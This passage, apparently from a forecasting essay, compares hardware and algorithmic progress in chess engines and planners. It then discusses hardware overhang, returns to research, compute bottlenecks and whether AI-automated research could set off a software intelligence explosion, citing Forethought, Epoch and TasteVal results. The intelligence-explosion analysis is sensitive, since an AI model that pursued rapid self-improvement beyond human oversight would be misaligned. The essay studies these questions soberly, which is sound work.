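With a four-year doubling time, better algorithms would have to add another 175 points to make up the difference, equivalent to a further 5.7-fold speedup. Their annual improvement would have to rise from 54%, the rate in Hippke's comparison, to 83%. The shortfall is smaller for programs that are already very strong. It is 70 points at the 28 points per doubling that Blass found for Stockfish near 100 million positions.

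For classical planners, a tenfold speedup lets LAMA solve an estimated additional 11% of all test tasks, so a 32-fold speedup would add about 17% and a 5.7-fold speedup about 8%. In the planner museum, newer planners solved an additional 14% of the instances between 2011 and 2023 on unchanged hardware. That pace would have to rise by about 70% to make up for slower hardware progress. This estimate is rough because the two tests use different problems and LAMA probably gains less near the time limit.

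Higher spending can make up the difference for a while. At unchanged prices, a buyer who wants 5.7 times as much computing power after ten years has to raise the budget by 19% a year. At that rate, a $1,000 budget grows to $5,700 after one decade, $32,000 after two and $181,000 after three. A single chess search would cost more because it would need about eight times as many cores, since eight Stockfish threads play only about as well as one thread running 5.6 times as fast.

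Planners that run on AI chips face no such shortfall yet. If the chips' performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, it would rise 54-fold in a decade. But spending on the chips cannot keep growing at its 2025 rate of 63% a year. Another ten years at that rate would raise it from $196 billion to about $26 trillion, most of current annual US output.

### Hardware overhang

Heavy spending on hardware could leave the world with more computing power than existing algorithms can use well, a hardware overhang like the one Hippke looked for in chess. When someone finds a much better algorithm, performance could jump because users would not have to wait for new chips.

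The jump could be especially large for systems that need much more computing to train than to run. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 10²⁵ operations over 100 days. The same machines can then perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹¹ operations per token and ten tokens a second, they could run about 1.2 million copies of the model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a lower figure of probably hundreds of thousands of copies for the models of the time. That many copies could work on separate planning problems immediately, although they would help less with a single problem whose steps depend on each other.

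Chess shows that a large hardware overhang can exist without producing a sudden gain. Desktop computers of the mid-1990s could have played far better with better software, but programmers closed the gap through many small improvements over more than a decade. Even Stockfish's switch to a neural network added only about 100 Elo points.

An overhang is also hard to measure in advance, though easy to see in hindsight. We cannot infer from Stockfish's performance at old hardware speeds how much better a future program could play on today's machines. For some tasks, such as adding two whole numbers, early methods were already close to the best possible, so there was never much overhang.

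Old machines may be unable to run new methods. A 1990s desktop would have needed more than 13,000 years to complete KataGo's first two days of training. This limit matters less for today's largest data centres, where a method that depends on scale would have the greatest advantage. A sudden gain from better algorithms is therefore possible, but it would take one unusually large discovery or many smaller ones in quick succession.

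### Returns to research effort

How quickly discoveries follow each other depends partly on how much research they take. Economists describe this with a model that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied to software:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *I* is the research effort and *θ* is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent *λ* describes how much progress speeds up with more effort, and *β* describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

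For software efficiency to grow at a steady rate, the extra research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. Efficiency then grows *r* = *λ*/*β* times as fast as effort. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort eventually makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the efficiency takes four times the effort.

Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters if AI systems do the research. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

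| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests run by its developers | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Number of authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | Number of authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (experience needed) | Number of authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Number of authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

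Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its progress and daily counts of tests, but its estimated *r* still depends heavily on the method. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the two gives an *r* of 2.4 rather than 0.83, but this assumes steady growth, which Stockfish did not have. The estimate of 0.83 is not significantly below 1, and it converts rating points to speed at a fixed rate of about 99 points per doubling. If recent doublings are worth fewer points, this fixed rate understates recent progress.

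The Stockfish estimate uses the number of tests as its input, so it measures the returns to experiments more than the returns to human thought. Achieving the extra 5.7-fold algorithmic speedup in the projection above would eventually take about eight times as much testing. Slower hardware would also make each test more expensive.

The satisfiability estimate deserves much less weight. Erdil and colleagues based it on the time leap challenge's conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and on the assumption that hardware had doubled every two years. That conclusion was doubtful, and single-task speed grew more slowly than the assumption implies. The researchers had only one growth figure for each of the four fields with author counts, so those results also depend on the researchers' starting assumptions.

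### Could software progress accelerate on fixed hardware?

Forethought uses the same model to ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI software research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In a simplified example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of these systems.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Time for each doubling |
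|---|---|---|
| **Progress slows down** | 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months |
| **Progress speeds up** | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, the second case would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months, so *r* must fall at some point, though nobody knows how far progress would get before then.

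Forethought estimates that *r* for AI software is about 1 to 4 under recent conditions, but 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. Progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency took one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about 30 times as efficient within a year.

The large adjustment for fixed hardware shows how uncertain the estimate is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that all the estimates come from years when compute also grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have required more hardware.

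Sceptics expect a shortage of compute to stop the acceleration, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out their argument with a standard economic formula for the speed of progress:

*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*K* is compute and *L* is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. If *ρ* is negative, the two are complements. As *L* grows without limit and *K* stays at 1, the term *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero, and *Y* approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/*ρ*).

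| *ρ* | Highest possible speed of progress |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Writers at Epoch AI cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. With that value, even an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers could make progress at most six times as fast.

Forethought considers a value between −0.2 and 0 more likely for AI research. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, not by factors of thousands, and the studies measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. More efficient algorithms also let each experiment use less compute, so researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware.

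Sceptics can argue that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This reply is weaker than it looks, because those experiments also became larger, and scale-dependent gains are easier to see in large experiments. Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

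Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace compute in AI research. They looked at whether four AI companies bought more compute per employee between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and used this to estimate an *elasticity of substitution*. If the elasticity is above 1, thinking can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1 (a negative *ρ*), compute becomes a bottleneck.

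Two versions of the model, fitted to the same 27 observations, support opposite conclusions. The first gave 2.58. The second, which counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute, gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

The data are also weak. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. That ratio of research to training compute is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two sources may define research compute differently.

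Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close AI research is to accelerating by itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculated that for this to happen, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from reported gains in engineers' productivity puts the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived. The feedback is therefore not yet strong enough, but they think it is getting stronger.

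If AI speeds up software progress, the acceleration could be brief. If AI can improve only some parts of the software, the parts it can't improve soon limit the overall gain, as in Amdahl's Law.

### AI systems that design experiments

Direct tests of AI researchers now give some evidence on whether better thinking can save compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

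Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert on each problem, a 2.3-fold gain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Hardware doubling every four years would take almost five years to produce the same gain. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Since December 2025, the leading models have become much quicker at reaching a good result. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their best results has kept improving at its earlier pace, with final scores doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

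A model classified 540 of the submissions and found no component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts produced nothing new by that standard either, so the test may be too short for major inventions.

All eight problems also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small for statistical significance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance, and one model rarely repeated an experiment to check.

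Jaffe and Sherburn note that agents reportedly already do a large amount of the research and development inside leading AI companies. That does not speed up a project much if people still have to do the slowest parts.

Research on classical planners may be easier to accelerate than research on language models. Testing a new heuristic takes minutes on an ordinary processor and gives a clear score, and language models have already written heuristics that compete with the best human ones. Compute is unlikely to be the bottleneck. The difficulty of the problems is a more serious limit, because on some of them A\* must search exponentially many states even with an almost perfect heuristic.

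### A warning from 2017

Geist (2017) warned in *(Automated) planning for tomorrow* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) that planning theory had advanced considerably while practical applications stagnated, and that if this continued, it "could hold back all of AI". Geist also described two better outcomes: modest progress with modest economic and military uses, or a breakout like that of reinforcement learning.

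Progress in classical planners is best described as modest. The best score in the planner museum rose by only 3% between 2018 and 2023, and LAMA was still competitive in 2023. "Stagnation" was already too strong a word for planning in the wider sense, since US grid operators had been scheduling power stations with integer programs since 2005.

Language models, which were developed outside the field of classical planning, went from solving almost none of the competition problems to rivalling the best planners. Much of this improvement probably came from training them to reason with reinforcement learning, the technique that Geist had used as a comparison. A 2017 forecast that extended the trend for classical planners would have missed this improvement, even if it had accurately separated their hardware gains from their algorithmic ones.
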